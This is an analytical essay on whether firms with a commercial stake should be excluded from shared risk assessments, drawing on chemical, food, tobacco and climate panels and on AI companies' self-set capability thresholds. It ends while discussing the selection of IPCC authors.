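# Excluding Interested Parties from Shared Scientific Risk Assessment: Conflicts of Interest, Legitimacy and Lost Information

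## Shared risk assessment, commercial stakes and the ways to limit a participant's role

A shared risk assessment is a scientific judgement of a danger, made by one body for many governments, agencies or firms to use. Expert committees make such assessments of food additives, pesticides, industrial chemicals and medicines, and newer bodies do comparable work on artificial intelligence (AI). A government that relies on such a committee saves the cost of repeating its work, but the committee's mistakes pass to every government that relies on it. The choice of members therefore matters more than it would for a single national panel.

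The people who know a hazardous product best often work for the company that sells it. In *Assessing the Reliability and Credibility of Industry Science and Scientists*, Barrow and Conrad (2005) pointed out that chemical manufacturers bear most of the cost of testing their products and that their scientists have expert knowledge of the chemicals. Barrow worked for Dow Chemical and Conrad for the American Chemistry Council, a trade association. The manufacturers also gain or lose money depending on the result of a risk assessment, which makes them and the people tied to them interested parties.

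The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had outside experts review its health assessment of 1,3-butadiene, an industrial chemical. According to GAO's *EPA's Science Advisory Board Panels* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, two of the experts owned shares in companies that made or distributed the chemical. EPA staff had not asked either of them for enough detail to know whether they needed official permission to serve. GAO criticized the agency for this failure to check, but did not claim that the shares had changed anyone's view.

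### Hazard, risk and threshold

An assessment may set out to establish a hazard, a risk or a threshold. A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of that harm under given conditions. A threshold is a level, fixed in advance, at which somebody has to act.

The sweetener aspartame illustrates all three. *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (IARC and JECFA, July 2023) presents two assessments of it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) assessed the hazard and classed aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", the third highest of its four levels, on the basis of limited evidence about one type of liver cancer. That class describes the strength of the evidence and doesn't indicate how much aspartame would be dangerous. The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which the World Health Organization (WHO)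 runs with the UN's food agency, assessed the risk at the amounts people consume. It found the evidence of a link with cancer in humans unconvincing and kept the existing daily limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A can of diet drink holds 200 or 300 milligrams, so an adult weighing 70 kilograms would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit.

AI companies have thresholds too, though each company currently writes its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a level called Critical, which requires safeguards during a model's development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. On 7 August 2026, in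 *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also stopped one form of training on its latest models for two weeks, which *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes partly to a separate security incident. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The threshold required safeguards but did not forbid release, and two days later OpenAI released the model with stronger protections, as *Safety overview* (2026) records.

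The Critical level is a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do without quantifying the harm likely to follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit harm directly. A risk threshold could require, for example, that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points. The two cases also differ in who made the judgement. JECFA does not sell sweeteners, whereas OpenAI wrote the threshold for its own product and based its August judgement on internal evaluations and expert assessments.

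Setting any threshold also requires a decision about how much harm is tolerable, which laboratory work cannot settle. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, observe that governments have not agreed on how much risk from AI to tolerate and argue that the question needs democratic deliberation. A company's toxicologist may well know more than anyone else about what a compound does in the liver, but that knowledge gives the toxicologist no special standing to decide how much risk other people should bear.

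### Conflict of interest, bias and intellectual commitment

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* applies the term to any situation in which a secondary interest might unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve, such as patients' welfare or sound research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

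On this definition, a conflict arises from a person's situation, so it exists whether or not the person gives way to it. Experts sometimes take offence and ask to be judged on their record. The Academies' committee answered that outsiders can seldom establish a person's motives, and that a serious attempt to do so would be slow and intrusive. It added that most people affected by a decision cannot tell whether it was sound, and those who can may find out only after the damage is done. The rules focus mainly on money for a similarly practical reason. The committee thought money was easier to measure than ambition, and so easier to regulate fairly, though it did not consider money more corrupting.

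Bias is a systematic lean in a judgement, whatever its cause. A toxicologist who has argued for twenty years that a chemical is safe, and has never taken money from its maker, has an intellectual commitment and perhaps a bias, but no financial conflict. A colleague with shares in the maker has a conflict even if every judgement the colleague makes is correct. Advisory bodies treat intellectual commitments and financial conflicts differently. WHO expects its experts to hold opinions and invites them partly for that reason. It makes an exception for somebody who leads an organisation with a fixed and often repeated public position on the question, because such a person could be expected to defend it. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2021) lets people with strong views serve as long as new evidence could still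 change their minds.

Both sides accept the distinction. Goozner (2006), in *Credibility of Scientists*, wrote for the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an advocacy group that wanted fewer industry scientists on US panels, and credited Barrow and Conrad with drawing it correctly. They disagree about which financial ties count as conflicts. WHO looks back four years. The Academies bar people with current financial interests in the outcome, ignore any single asset worth less than $15,000, and ask members only to disclose relationships that ended within the past five years. CSPI counted any financial tie in the last five years to a relevant company or industry. Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*, reported that by CSPI's measure at least 56 of 320 experts on 21 Academy committees had a conflict. The Academies replied that such a definition would make it nearly impossible to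 recruit qualified members. Readers therefore need to know which definition was used to interpret a figure for the share of "conflicted" experts.

### The stages of an assessment

An assessment passes through six stages, and an interested party can influence any of them.

A risk assessment begins with someone choosing the question. IARC asked whether aspartame can cause cancer, and JECFA asked how much of it a person can safely consume. A drinks manufacturer would presumably prefer headlines about JECFA's answer. Next, someone supplies the data. For aspartame, both bodies used published papers, government reports and studies that companies or others had carried out for regulators. Whoever then drafts the report decides how much space each study gets. Critics from inside or outside the panel look for errors, and the members decide on a conclusion. Finally, in some bodies, a sponsor or a group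 of governments approves the summary that most readers will see. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments go through it line by line.

Different people can do each of these jobs. WHO's "temporary advisers" write working papers and join the discussion, but only members make the decision. The Singapore Consensus (2025), by Song, Xue and colleagues, is an example from AI, though it sets research priorities rather than assessing a particular danger. A committee of eight people from universities and research institutes, with no company staff, wrote the first draft. More than a hundred conference participants, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then commented on it over several rounds, and company staff played a large part in the criticism.

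### Measures from disclosure to exclusion

The mildest measure is disclosure, which lets the person participate fully while colleagues and readers know about the interest. WHO recommends this for minor interests and concedes that it does not remove the conflict, but it lets others weigh the person's views more carefully. Its value depends largely on how specific the disclosure is. GAO found that EPA panellists declared their interests aloud at the first meeting, but that the minutes did not record these statements systematically. It also found that one panellist had disclosed only "public pronouncements", without explaining how they related to the subject.

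Rules on balanced membership apply to the panel as a whole. US law requires federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced in their points of view. WHO tells its staff to aim for a majority of experts with no declared interest that might raise a conflict, and for a chair with none at all. Balance is harder to achieve than to promise. On the Academy committees it studied, CSPI counted 66 scientists whose positions it classed as pro-industry and nine whom it classed as having close links to environmental or public-interest groups.

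A recused member withdraws from one matter and stays on the panel for the rest. WHO calls this partial exclusion and has the expert either leave for part of the meeting or join the discussion but leave before the decision.

A waiver lets a person with a known conflict serve because the panel needs their expertise. In US federal practice, the appointing official must find that the need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. The National Academies set a narrower test. They can grant a waiver only after failing to find anyone else who has the expertise, is available and is free of conflict, and they must then publish that fact.

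Observers attend, and may speak if the chair allows it, but they do not draft or decide. WHO does not ask them for a declaration of interests, since everyone knows whom they represent. Exclusion from judgement goes further by keeping the person out of the group that weighs the evidence and reaches the conclusion. A declaration form that WHO (2020) gives to experts states that a significant interest may bar them from taking any part in the work. Staff who are unsure whether to go that far should ask whether a well-informed "reasonable person on the street" would think the proceedings tainted.

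The strictest measure is to exclude the party's evidence as well. This is a separate step, because a panel can refuse a company's scientist a seat and still read the company's studies. When Barrow and Conrad surveyed US federal law in 2005, they found no rule requiring agencies to ignore or discount a study because of who had paid for it, and they found several statutes requiring agencies to consider what affected parties submit.

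The table sets out what an interested person may still do under a typical version of each measure.

| Measure | Supply data | Draft | Criticise | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced membership | Yes | Yes, with others of opposing views | Yes | Yes, as one voice among several |
| Recusal | Yes | Not on that matter | Sometimes | Not on that matter |
| Waiver | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
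| Observer status | Yes | No | If the chair allows | No |
| Exclusion from judgement | Yes | No | Only from outside | No |
| Exclusion of evidence too | No | No | No | No |

The table has no column for choosing the question or approving the summary because these measures apply to panel members, who usually do neither. A sponsor generally picks the topic before the panel exists. Even if a strict rule excludes a company from the panel, the company may still be able to lobby the officials who write the panel's instructions.

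### Three positions and where they part

Advocates of exclusion would keep parties with a commercial stake out of the group that judges the evidence, whether or not the panel uses their studies. Advocates of participation would let interested experts sit and decide alongside everyone else, with disclosure and balance as safeguards. A middle position is that a panel should take interested parties' evidence and criticism but give them no vote, which is roughly how IARC runs its cancer reviews. Few people hold any of these views without exceptions. Barrow and Conrad, who argued for participation, accepted that a concrete financial interest in the subject should normally disqualify a person unless the panel badly needs them, but they opposed treating industry employment as disqualifying in itself.

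Much of the disagreement is about how much interests sway judgement. Schmidt reported that CSPI, after two and a half years of work, had found no evidence that industry ties altered the Academies' conclusions. Goozner, a coauthor of the CSPI report, wondered whether such ties make committees less bold. This worry is reasonable but hard to test, because nobody knows what the same committee would have written without the ties.

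The sides also disagree about how much expertise panels lose by excluding interested parties. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* argues that barring everyone who has ever worked with the food industry would tilt panels towards epidemiologists and biomedical scientists, who know how diet relates to disease, and away from people with practical knowledge of food and its ingredients. The loss is presumably small in fields where universities train plenty of independent specialists and large in fields where nearly all specialists work for a few firms.

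Excluding an interested party would matter less if panels could get its information another way. For regulated chemicals they partly can, because studies done under the official laboratory rules come with raw data that authorities may inspect. AI has no settled equivalent, and companies often use private tests that outsiders cannot check to judge whether thresholds have been met. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes addressing this problem with a common minimum and a shared way of measuring.

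The remaining dispute is about what makes people trust a panel. The National Academies warned that people may reject even a valid finding if it came from a setting where secondary interests were prominent, which favours exclusion. AI specialists' opinions support exclusion less clearly. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in 2024, about a fifth of them from the private sector, to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second highest. Letting AI companies set thresholds alone scored −1.43, the lowest. But the experts also agreed that companies should provide input (1.12) and that thresholds should be set by panels of companies, governments, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

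## The case for excluding organisations with a commercial stake

Advocates of exclusion can make their case without accusing anyone of dishonesty. *Scientific Integrity* (2025), from the Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), recommends that the EPA disqualify any reviewer who has taken industry money for research, analysis or advocacy on the chemical under review. Its reasons are similar to those given by scientists who want strict rules for a new UN panel on chemicals.

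### Money and other leanings

Every panel member has leanings, so advocates of exclusion have to explain why financial interests should be treated differently. The UCSF programme argues that members with ties to chemical manufacturers all have a reason to find the chemical under review safe, whereas other leanings, such as attachment to a theory or a desire for reputation, can pull the panel in different directions.

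Averaging a panel's estimates reduces random errors but not a bias that several members share. Suppose ten members each estimate a risk, and their personal leanings throw each estimate off by about 10 per cent, at random. Most of the error cancels in the average, leaving about 3 per cent, or under 2 per cent with forty members. If four in every ten members also understate the risk by 10 per cent because of money, the average comes out 4 per cent too low, and enlarging the panel in the same proportions does not correct this.

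The argument is weakest in assuming that non-financial biases point in different directions. Toxicologists who trained in the same tradition may share an assumption without noticing it. Financial interests sometimes differ too, since a company that sells a substitute gains if the panel condemns the original. The UCSF programme's main evidence is the funding effect, in which sponsored studies favour their sponsor more often than other studies do. This evidence concerns research, and separate evidence is needed on whether financial ties also change how panel members vote. In *Everyone has interests*, Öberg and Scheringer (2024) nevertheless dismissed the reply in their title as a red herring.

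### Influence that a vote count misses

Many panels agree on a text without a vote that would reveal who shaped it. The person who words the question or chooses the starting assumption may largely determine the answer.

The EPA's review of hexavalent chromium, a form of the metal that can contaminate drinking water, is one example. High doses cause intestinal tumours in mice. If the tumours appear only after long damage to the gut lining, doses too low to cause that damage should carry no cancer risk. If chromium damages DNA directly, regulators usually assume that every dose adds some risk. A member who persuades colleagues to assume that a safe level exists unless the evidence shows otherwise shifts the burden of proof before anyone reaches a conclusion. The opposite assumption shifts it too, so no drafter is neutral, but one with ties to a chromium producer has a financial reason to assume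 a safe level.

Excluding company scientists from the panel would not stop industries from exaggerating the flaws of studies, hiding who paid for research or lobbying so heavily that officials hear little else in a public consultation. *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste and Pollution* (2023), a Stockholm University brief for UN negotiators, lists all three among the ways industries have countered unwelcome science.

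### A bias of unknown size

A panel could keep an interested member and correct for that member's bias, but only if it knew how large the bias was. If the panel knew that someone always estimated half the true risk, it could double that person's figure. A declaration of interests can show that a member has consulted for a manufacturer, but not whether the work changed the member's estimate by a tenth, by a factor of ten or not at all.

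The UCSF programme argues that disclosure can make matters worse, citing research in which people who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice, either because they felt they had given fair warning or because they expected listeners to discount what they said. *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology* reports the view of David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, that nobody can manage conflicts of interest and that eliminating them is the only effective remedy. It adds that this is difficult in practice because governments promote partnerships with companies, and universities let their staff consult for them, which leaves fewer experts without ties.

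A panel that excludes a person, and so gives their judgement no weight, is also guessing that their bias would do more harm than their knowledge would do good.

### What the people at risk can reasonably accept

The remaining argument for exclusion is about public trust, and it would hold even if every interested member judged perfectly. People who drink contaminated water can't repeat the toxicology, so they have to rely on the procedure. If the company that sells the chemical helped write the assessment, they have a reason to reject it, because the company gains from a finding of safety and the people drinking the water are harmed if that finding is wrong. The same principle in law is that nobody should be a judge in their own cause.

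The UN Environment Programme's *Proposal for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel* (2023), drafted for the new chemicals panel, calls it essential to avoid a situation in which a reasonable person could dismiss the panel's work because of a perceived conflict. This is a claim about what people are entitled to expect, and experiments are needed to establish whether exclusion actually makes them trust a panel more.

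The people at risk have interests too, sometimes financial ones, such as a claim for compensation. The UCSF programme wants representatives of heavily exposed communities on EPA panels, including people without postgraduate degrees. A manufacturer could object that this also lets an affected party judge its own case. The best reply is probably that these people did not choose the exposure and do not profit from it, but that is an argument about fairness and doesn't make their judgement more accurate.

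### The UCSF programme's objections to three nominees

In *Comments on the Request for Nominations for the Science Advisory Board* (2022), the UCSF programme applied its principles to candidates for the chromium panel and objected to three of them.

The clearest case was a scientist at a consulting firm who had studied how chromium causes tumours in mice, funded by the chromium panel of the American Chemistry Council. In one paper, the scientist and colleagues stated that the funder could review the draft study design and manuscripts but could comment only on their clarity, not on the interpretation of the findings. The UCSF programme took this to mean that the funder had been active in every phase of the research, which is a stronger claim than the statement supports. Still, a scientist whom the industry had paid to study the central question would have reviewed the EPA's answer to it.

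Another candidate was a university researcher with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, a chemical company and a body called the Arsenic Science Task Force. The task force's members included mining, farming and wood-treatment groups, though it is hard to tell from the name who pays for it. The researcher's only listed paper on chromium had the consultant as a coauthor and industry funding.

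The objection to the last candidate, a toxicologist at the Texas environmental regulator, is harder to defend. The toxicologist reported that the state had paid for all of the work. The UCSF programme replied that the toxicologist had cited and worked with industry scientists, that the regulator was close to the companies it regulated, and that the toxicologist had already taken a position on whether chromium has a safe level. Yet an appendix to the same comments asks the EPA not to exclude anyone for non-financial interests, because panels need a variety of views. The programme relied partly on the EPA's additional criterion of an "appearance of a loss of impartiality", but its objection still extended a rule about financial interests to opinions and professional associations.

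The Texas case is also in some tension with the UCSF programme's position on public funding. In *The fox shouldn't guard the hen house*, the programme argued that a government grant is not a financial conflict, because the agency has no financial interest in the outcome of the work it funds. This was disputed at the time. In 2017 the EPA had barred its own grant holders from its advisory committees, and a federal court struck the rule down in 2020.

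The UCSF programme's argument is persuasive for a typical health grant, since a research institute earns nothing if chromium is found safe. Scientists may hope that alarming results will attract further grants, but that incentive is less direct than a manufacturer's interest in selling its product. The argument is weaker where the government uses the chemical or must pay to clean it up. The US armed forces, for example, have long used chromium coatings on aircraft.

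The UCSF programme would have the EPA record a study's funding as one possible source of bias among several, and then weigh company studies with the rest rather than discard them. Its position on panel members has become stricter. In 2022 it accepted that some people with conflicts of interest might serve if members from non-profit groups without industry money balanced them. By 2025 it wanted the EPA to disqualify such people early and to follow IARC in inviting a few for their knowledge without letting them draft or evaluate.

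### Tobacco as the precedent

Governments have already excluded the tobacco industry by treaty. In the 1990s, lawsuits in the United States forced cigarette makers to release millions of internal documents. These showed that company scientists had privately accepted for decades that smoking causes cancer, while the companies told the public that the question was open. The companies also paid for research that helped make it seem open, and a 1969 memo from the manufacturer Brown & Williamson described doubt as the company's product. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the leading companies had broken US racketeering law by deceiving the public.

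WHO commissioned an inquiry into what the documents revealed about its own work. The inquiry reported in 2000 that tobacco companies had secretly paid consultants who were also working for WHO. The companies had attacked WHO through outside organisations that concealed the industry's role, and had lobbied other UN agencies to resist tobacco control.

UCSF researchers Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz used the documents to trace a campaign against an IARC study of second-hand smoke and lung cancer. The study cost about $2 million over ten years, and the cigarette maker Philip Morris planned to spend that much in a single year to counter it, plus up to $4 million on research. Hardly any of the campaign required a seat on a panel, and the secret payments would have gone undetected under any rule that relied on people to declare their interests.

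Article 5.3 of WHO's tobacco convention, which took effect in 2005, requires member countries to protect their tobacco-control policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines that the members adopted in 2008 start from the principle that the industry's interests and public health are irreconcilable. Under the guidelines, governments should meet companies only when regulation strictly requires it, make those meetings transparent and refuse partnerships. They should also keep anyone who works for the industry or to further its interests off government committees and advisory groups that set or carry out tobacco-control policy. The guidelines apply equally to state-owned tobacco companies, since a government that sells cigarettes also has a commercial stake.

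They also tell governments to make the companies report on their production, marketing and lobbying. So even the strictest precedent excludes the industry from decisions but still requires information from it.

The tobacco precedent fits other industries less well. No level of smoking is safe, so a health authority cannot reach its goal while cigarette companies keep their market. Independent researchers had also established that smoking kills long before 2005, so governments lost little knowledge by excluding the companies. The maker of a water disinfectant, by contrast, could accept a limit on exposure and stay in business, and a panel may need the maker's data to decide where the limit should be.

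The history of concealment carries over better, at least to particular firms. In 2005 the chemical company DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon. Goozner recounted that at about that time CSPI and another campaign group were objecting to two nominees for the EPA's panel on PFOA. A record like DuPont's is a good reason to keep a company off a panel judging its product, but a weaker reason to exclude a competitor with no such record. Article 5.3, by contrast, applies to a whole industry.

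### Fossil fuels and the UN chemicals panel

Some campaigners want to exclude whole industries. In a press release from CIEL and IPEN, two environmental organisations, a CIEL campaigner argued that those with a vested interest in profiting from pollution "have no place" in the UN chemicals panel or in talks on a plastics treaty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does not bar any industry, and people from fossil fuel companies have co-written some of its major reports. The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), which applies to the panel's leaders, lead authors, review editors and technical staff, requires each person's interests to be assessed individually.

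Governments founded the chemicals panel in June 2025 to do for chemicals, waste and pollution what the climate panel does for climate. Two years earlier, in *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution*, Schäffer, Groh and colleagues (2023) had argued for strict rules. They proposed letting experts with a conflict attend as observers but excluding them from the core work and the decisions, with independent audits of compliance. Schäffer compared the proposal to WHO's restrictions on the tobacco industry. According to Chemistry World's *Vested interests pose threat to chemical waste and plastic pollution initiatives*, the scientists doubted that company data would be very reliable but thought companies could still supply data as observers. *Key Principles for the Intergovernmental Science–Policy Panel on Chemicals and Waste* says conflict rules should also cover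 people who act for companies through broader associations.

UNEP's 2023 draft was milder. It counted only current interests as conflicts and, like the National Academies, treated strong opinions separately. A committee of 14 would review each expert's declaration. An expert with a conflict could sell the asset concerned or accept recusal. In exceptional cases the committee could let an expert with a conflict serve, if the expert's contribution was "unique" and the committee published its reasons. Industry employees could therefore have served in some circumstances.

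Governments have since negotiated over a later draft without agreeing on it. IPEN's *Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel* (2026) shows that in January they still disputed whether to count only current interests or also those from the past four years, and whether experts must declare every interest or only those they themselves consider "significant and relevant". IPEN wanted experts to declare all interests, including those from the past four years, and wanted the declarations to be public. It also opposed a procedure for protecting commercially sensitive information, saying that the climate panel has no such procedure.

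The panel's first plenary, in February 2026, never reached the conflict policy. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) records that members could not agree on rules of procedure and so adopted no agenda. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the first session of the Plenary* (2026) attributes the deadlock to a small group of countries that refused to discuss anything else first. The EU had hoped to work on the conflict policy only if time allowed, so we can learn little from the delay about how governments would choose between exclusion and participation.

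Members met informally in Bangkok in October to work on the rules of procedure, and Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* lists an online briefing for 14 December. The first plenary has yet to resume, and as of early December 2026 the panel has no conflict-of-interest policy in force. In the founding document, governments agreed that representatives of non-governmental organisations, which in UN practice include trade associations, may observe the panel's expert committee. These observers may not vote or block a consensus, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025). The rule does not address whether a company's employee could join the committee as an expert.

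## The case for letting them take part in the judgement

Much of the open argument for letting industry scientists serve on review panels comes from industry, though some of the supporting evidence comes from people with no commercial interest. Barrow and Conrad, of Dow Chemical and the American Chemistry Council, argued that industry scientists should be eligible on the same terms as anyone else, based on their knowledge, training and experience.

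### One pool of experts for both sides

Drug companies and the agencies that review their new drugs seek advice from much the same specialists. McComas, Tuite and Sherman called this the "shared pool" dilemma in *Conflicted scientists* (2005). A rule against financial ties excludes many of the specialists an agency most wants, as well as people who learned the subject by practising it. For example, owners of blood banks generally do not sit on the blood products committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

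Suppose 60 people know a class of drugs well, 40 of them have ties to a manufacturer, and one in four of those invited has time to serve. An agency that needs a panel of 12 can expect 15 acceptances if it ignores ties. If it excludes everyone with ties, it can expect only five and has to fill the other seven seats with people from neighbouring fields.

The pool of experts is not completely fixed. McComas and colleagues noted that universities keep training new specialists, and that US law sets no standard for expertise, which gives agencies some latitude in choosing them. Companies may also choose consultants partly because they like the consultants' opinions. If so, a strict rule excludes people who are more favourable to the product as well as more knowledgeable.

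McComas and colleagues left an anonymous questionnaire at each committee member's seat at 11 FDA meetings in 2003, and 92 of 139 members returned it. On a scale from 1 to 7, members gave an average of 6.1 both to the impartiality of the process and to the fairness of the conflict rules to the public. But in written comments, some complained that the rules kept out people who understood the subject and let in people who didn't, and one wrote that the FDA "prefers ignorance to perceived conflicts". The researchers concluded that many members worried more about colleagues without expertise than about those with minor conflicts.

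These are opinions from people with a reason to think well of their own committees. Only 50 members wrote comments, and some of the complaints may have come from non-voting industry representatives, who also received the questionnaire. The survey could not measure how much expertise the FDA had lost.

### What companies know and do not publish

A manufacturer's staff know things that never reach a journal, such as which impurities appear when a batch goes wrong or how customers misuse the product. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and can't easily write down. A panel can request documents, but it may not know which ones to ask for.

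The reaction that produces the herbicide 2,4,5-T, an ingredient of Agent Orange, also forms dioxin if it runs too hot. Dioxin is far more toxic than the herbicide. Manufacturers learned about the problem partly from skin disease among their own workers. A panel that read only studies of the pure herbicide would have missed the danger, and a process chemist could have pointed it out. But when Dow called a meeting about the impurity in 1965, it invited rival manufacturers and no federal regulators. A company chemist on a panel can share such knowledge only if the employer allows it.

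Advocates of participation also expect a panel to catch more errors when its members include people who know the product. A member who hears a colleague misread a test protocol can correct the mistake at once, whereas an outside critic may not see it until months later, after the panel has based a conclusion on it.

Frederick Anderson, a lawyer with 30 years' experience on National Academies committees, argued in *Improving Scientific Advice to Government* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that criticism from other panellists would restrain interested members. He expected panellists who know about a colleague's ties to examine that colleague's arguments more critically, and strong experts to correct weak reasoning. He wanted panels to hold more discussions in private, where members could abandon their public positions more easily. He admitted that his case rested on impressions, not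 data.

The two arguments for participation conflict. Colleagues can correct a company's scientist only if they know enough to recognise a mistake, but the scientist is invited because the other members lack that knowledge. Participation is therefore safest when several other members understand the product, although the panel then has the least need for the company's scientist.

### Whether participants accept the result

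Advocates also argue that companies are more likely to act on a finding they helped to make. A manufacturer whose own toxicologist signed the assessment would presumably find it awkward to attack the assessment in court.

Psychologists who study procedural justice have found that people more readily accept decisions, sometimes even unfavourable ones, when they consider the procedure fair. McComas and colleagues also cite a 1979 study in which people who saw their say as limited were more frustrated than people who had none. If companies react the same way, a non-voting seat could frustrate them more than no seat. But a company, which has shareholders and lawyers, can take part in an assessment and still sue over the result.

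In the FDA survey, members' satisfaction depended mainly on whether they thought their work was useful to the agency and affected its policies. Whether they thought the conflict rules were fair made no clear difference. If companies are similar, participation will win their support only to the extent that it gives them real influence, which is what advocates of exclusion object to.

### Balance and disclosure in place of a purity test

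Another argument is that no expert is free of interests, so a panel that accepts only disinterested experts will either find nobody or wrongly believe that its members qualify. Anderson thought that more expert candidates are more likely to have at least mild conflicts and biases.

Barrow and Conrad applied the argument to their critics. They pointed out that a public-interest representative who is also a paid expert witness in a lawsuit on the same subject may have a financial conflict. They also criticised an article by staff of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that opposed having industry scientists on review panels. A foundation had given the group $210,000 over three years for a campaign to remove industry-funded scientists from EPA advisory boards.

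The American Chemistry Council used the same reasoning against IARC, the cancer agency, in *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks* (2019). It objected that IARC "continues to relegate" experts from outside universities and research institutes to observer status. It argued that government and non-profit studies can be biased too, and that some researchers suffer from "white hat bias", distorting information for a cause they consider righteous. The Council represents companies whose products IARC classifies, and it complained in the same statement that classifying a product as a carcinogen sets off regulatory and commercial decisions around the world.

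The Council is right that other people have biases. That is a good reason to scrutinize academics and campaigners, but it doesn't mean that adding a manufacturer's employee will make the panel more accurate, because opposing biases cancel only if they are about the same size.

Advocates of participation disagree about what a panel should balance and whether an agency should waive direct conflicts of interest. Barrow and Conrad read the federal requirement of balance to mean that a panel may not exclude any interest or let one dominate. Anderson thought agencies should choose members to balance scientific disciplines, not interest groups. Barrow and Conrad would let an agency waive a direct conflict if it needed the person badly enough, but Anderson doubted that any waiver could help a scientist who had to choose between sound judgement and an employer's wishes.

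This exposes a weakness in the industry case. Barrow and Conrad give industry scientists' "unique knowledge and insight" about a chemical as a reason to invite them. The person most likely to have that knowledge is an employee of a company that earns significant revenue from the chemical, but Barrow and Conrad use such an employee reviewing the government's assessment as their example of a possible conflict. Unless the agency grants a waiver, their rule would more readily admit a toxicologist from an unrelated company, who may know no more about the chemical than a university toxicologist does.

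### Experiments on disclosure

Anderson's remedy was "disclosure rather than disqualification", which works only if people who hear about a conflict adjust for it correctly. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by asking students to estimate how much money was in jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and received advice from other students who had examined it more closely. The experimenters paid the estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the estimators' accuracy too, and paid the rest more when the estimators guessed high. They told only some of the estimators about this conflict.

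Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but by less than the extra $4. Disclosure made their estimates less accurate and reduced their earnings, while the advisers earned more.

Later experiments gave mixed results. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found, as their title states, that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurts nor helps. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and many avoided one when they knew they would have to disclose it. On this evidence, disclosure may do more good before a panel forms, by discouraging people from taking on ties, than after it meets.

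The coin experiment differs from a scientific panel in ways that favour Anderson. The students had little expertise and no reputation at stake, whereas panel members know the subject and can demand to see the data. A trial at a medical journal came closer to a panel's conditions. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned expert reviewers to see or not see authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. Those who saw them rated the manuscripts much as the others did. The reviewers may have been right to give the declared ties little weight, but the trial gives little reason to expect experts to discount a colleague's views automatically.

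### Company scientists on the climate panel

The IPCC is a large-scale example of participation. The IPCC (2011) created its conflict-of-interest policy after the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, recommended one. Under the current version, the IPCC expects its author teams to include people with different affiliations. Like the National Academies, it distinguishes conflicts of interest from strong opinions, which it thinks a mixed team can balance. A person has a conflict only if they have a current interest and could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions.

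Authors declare their interests before they start work, and the leaders of their working group review the forms. As in UNEP's draft for the chemicals panel, the remedies for a conflict are selling the asset, recusal or, in exceptional cases, a published exemption for a "unique contribution". People who helped write a text should also avoid approving it on behalf of a government.

The IPCC received 1,211 nominations for its next report on ways to cut emissions and chose 222 authors and review editors, according to its *Progress Reports* (2025). The selection criteria covered expertise, range of views, region, gender and previous experience with the panel. Mustafa Babiker, an economist who had worked for the oil company Saudi Aramco for almost two decades, was chosen to lead a chapter. Mathiesen (2025) reported in *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report* that the Saudi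 government had nominated Babiker and that climate campaigners saw this as corporate interference in science.

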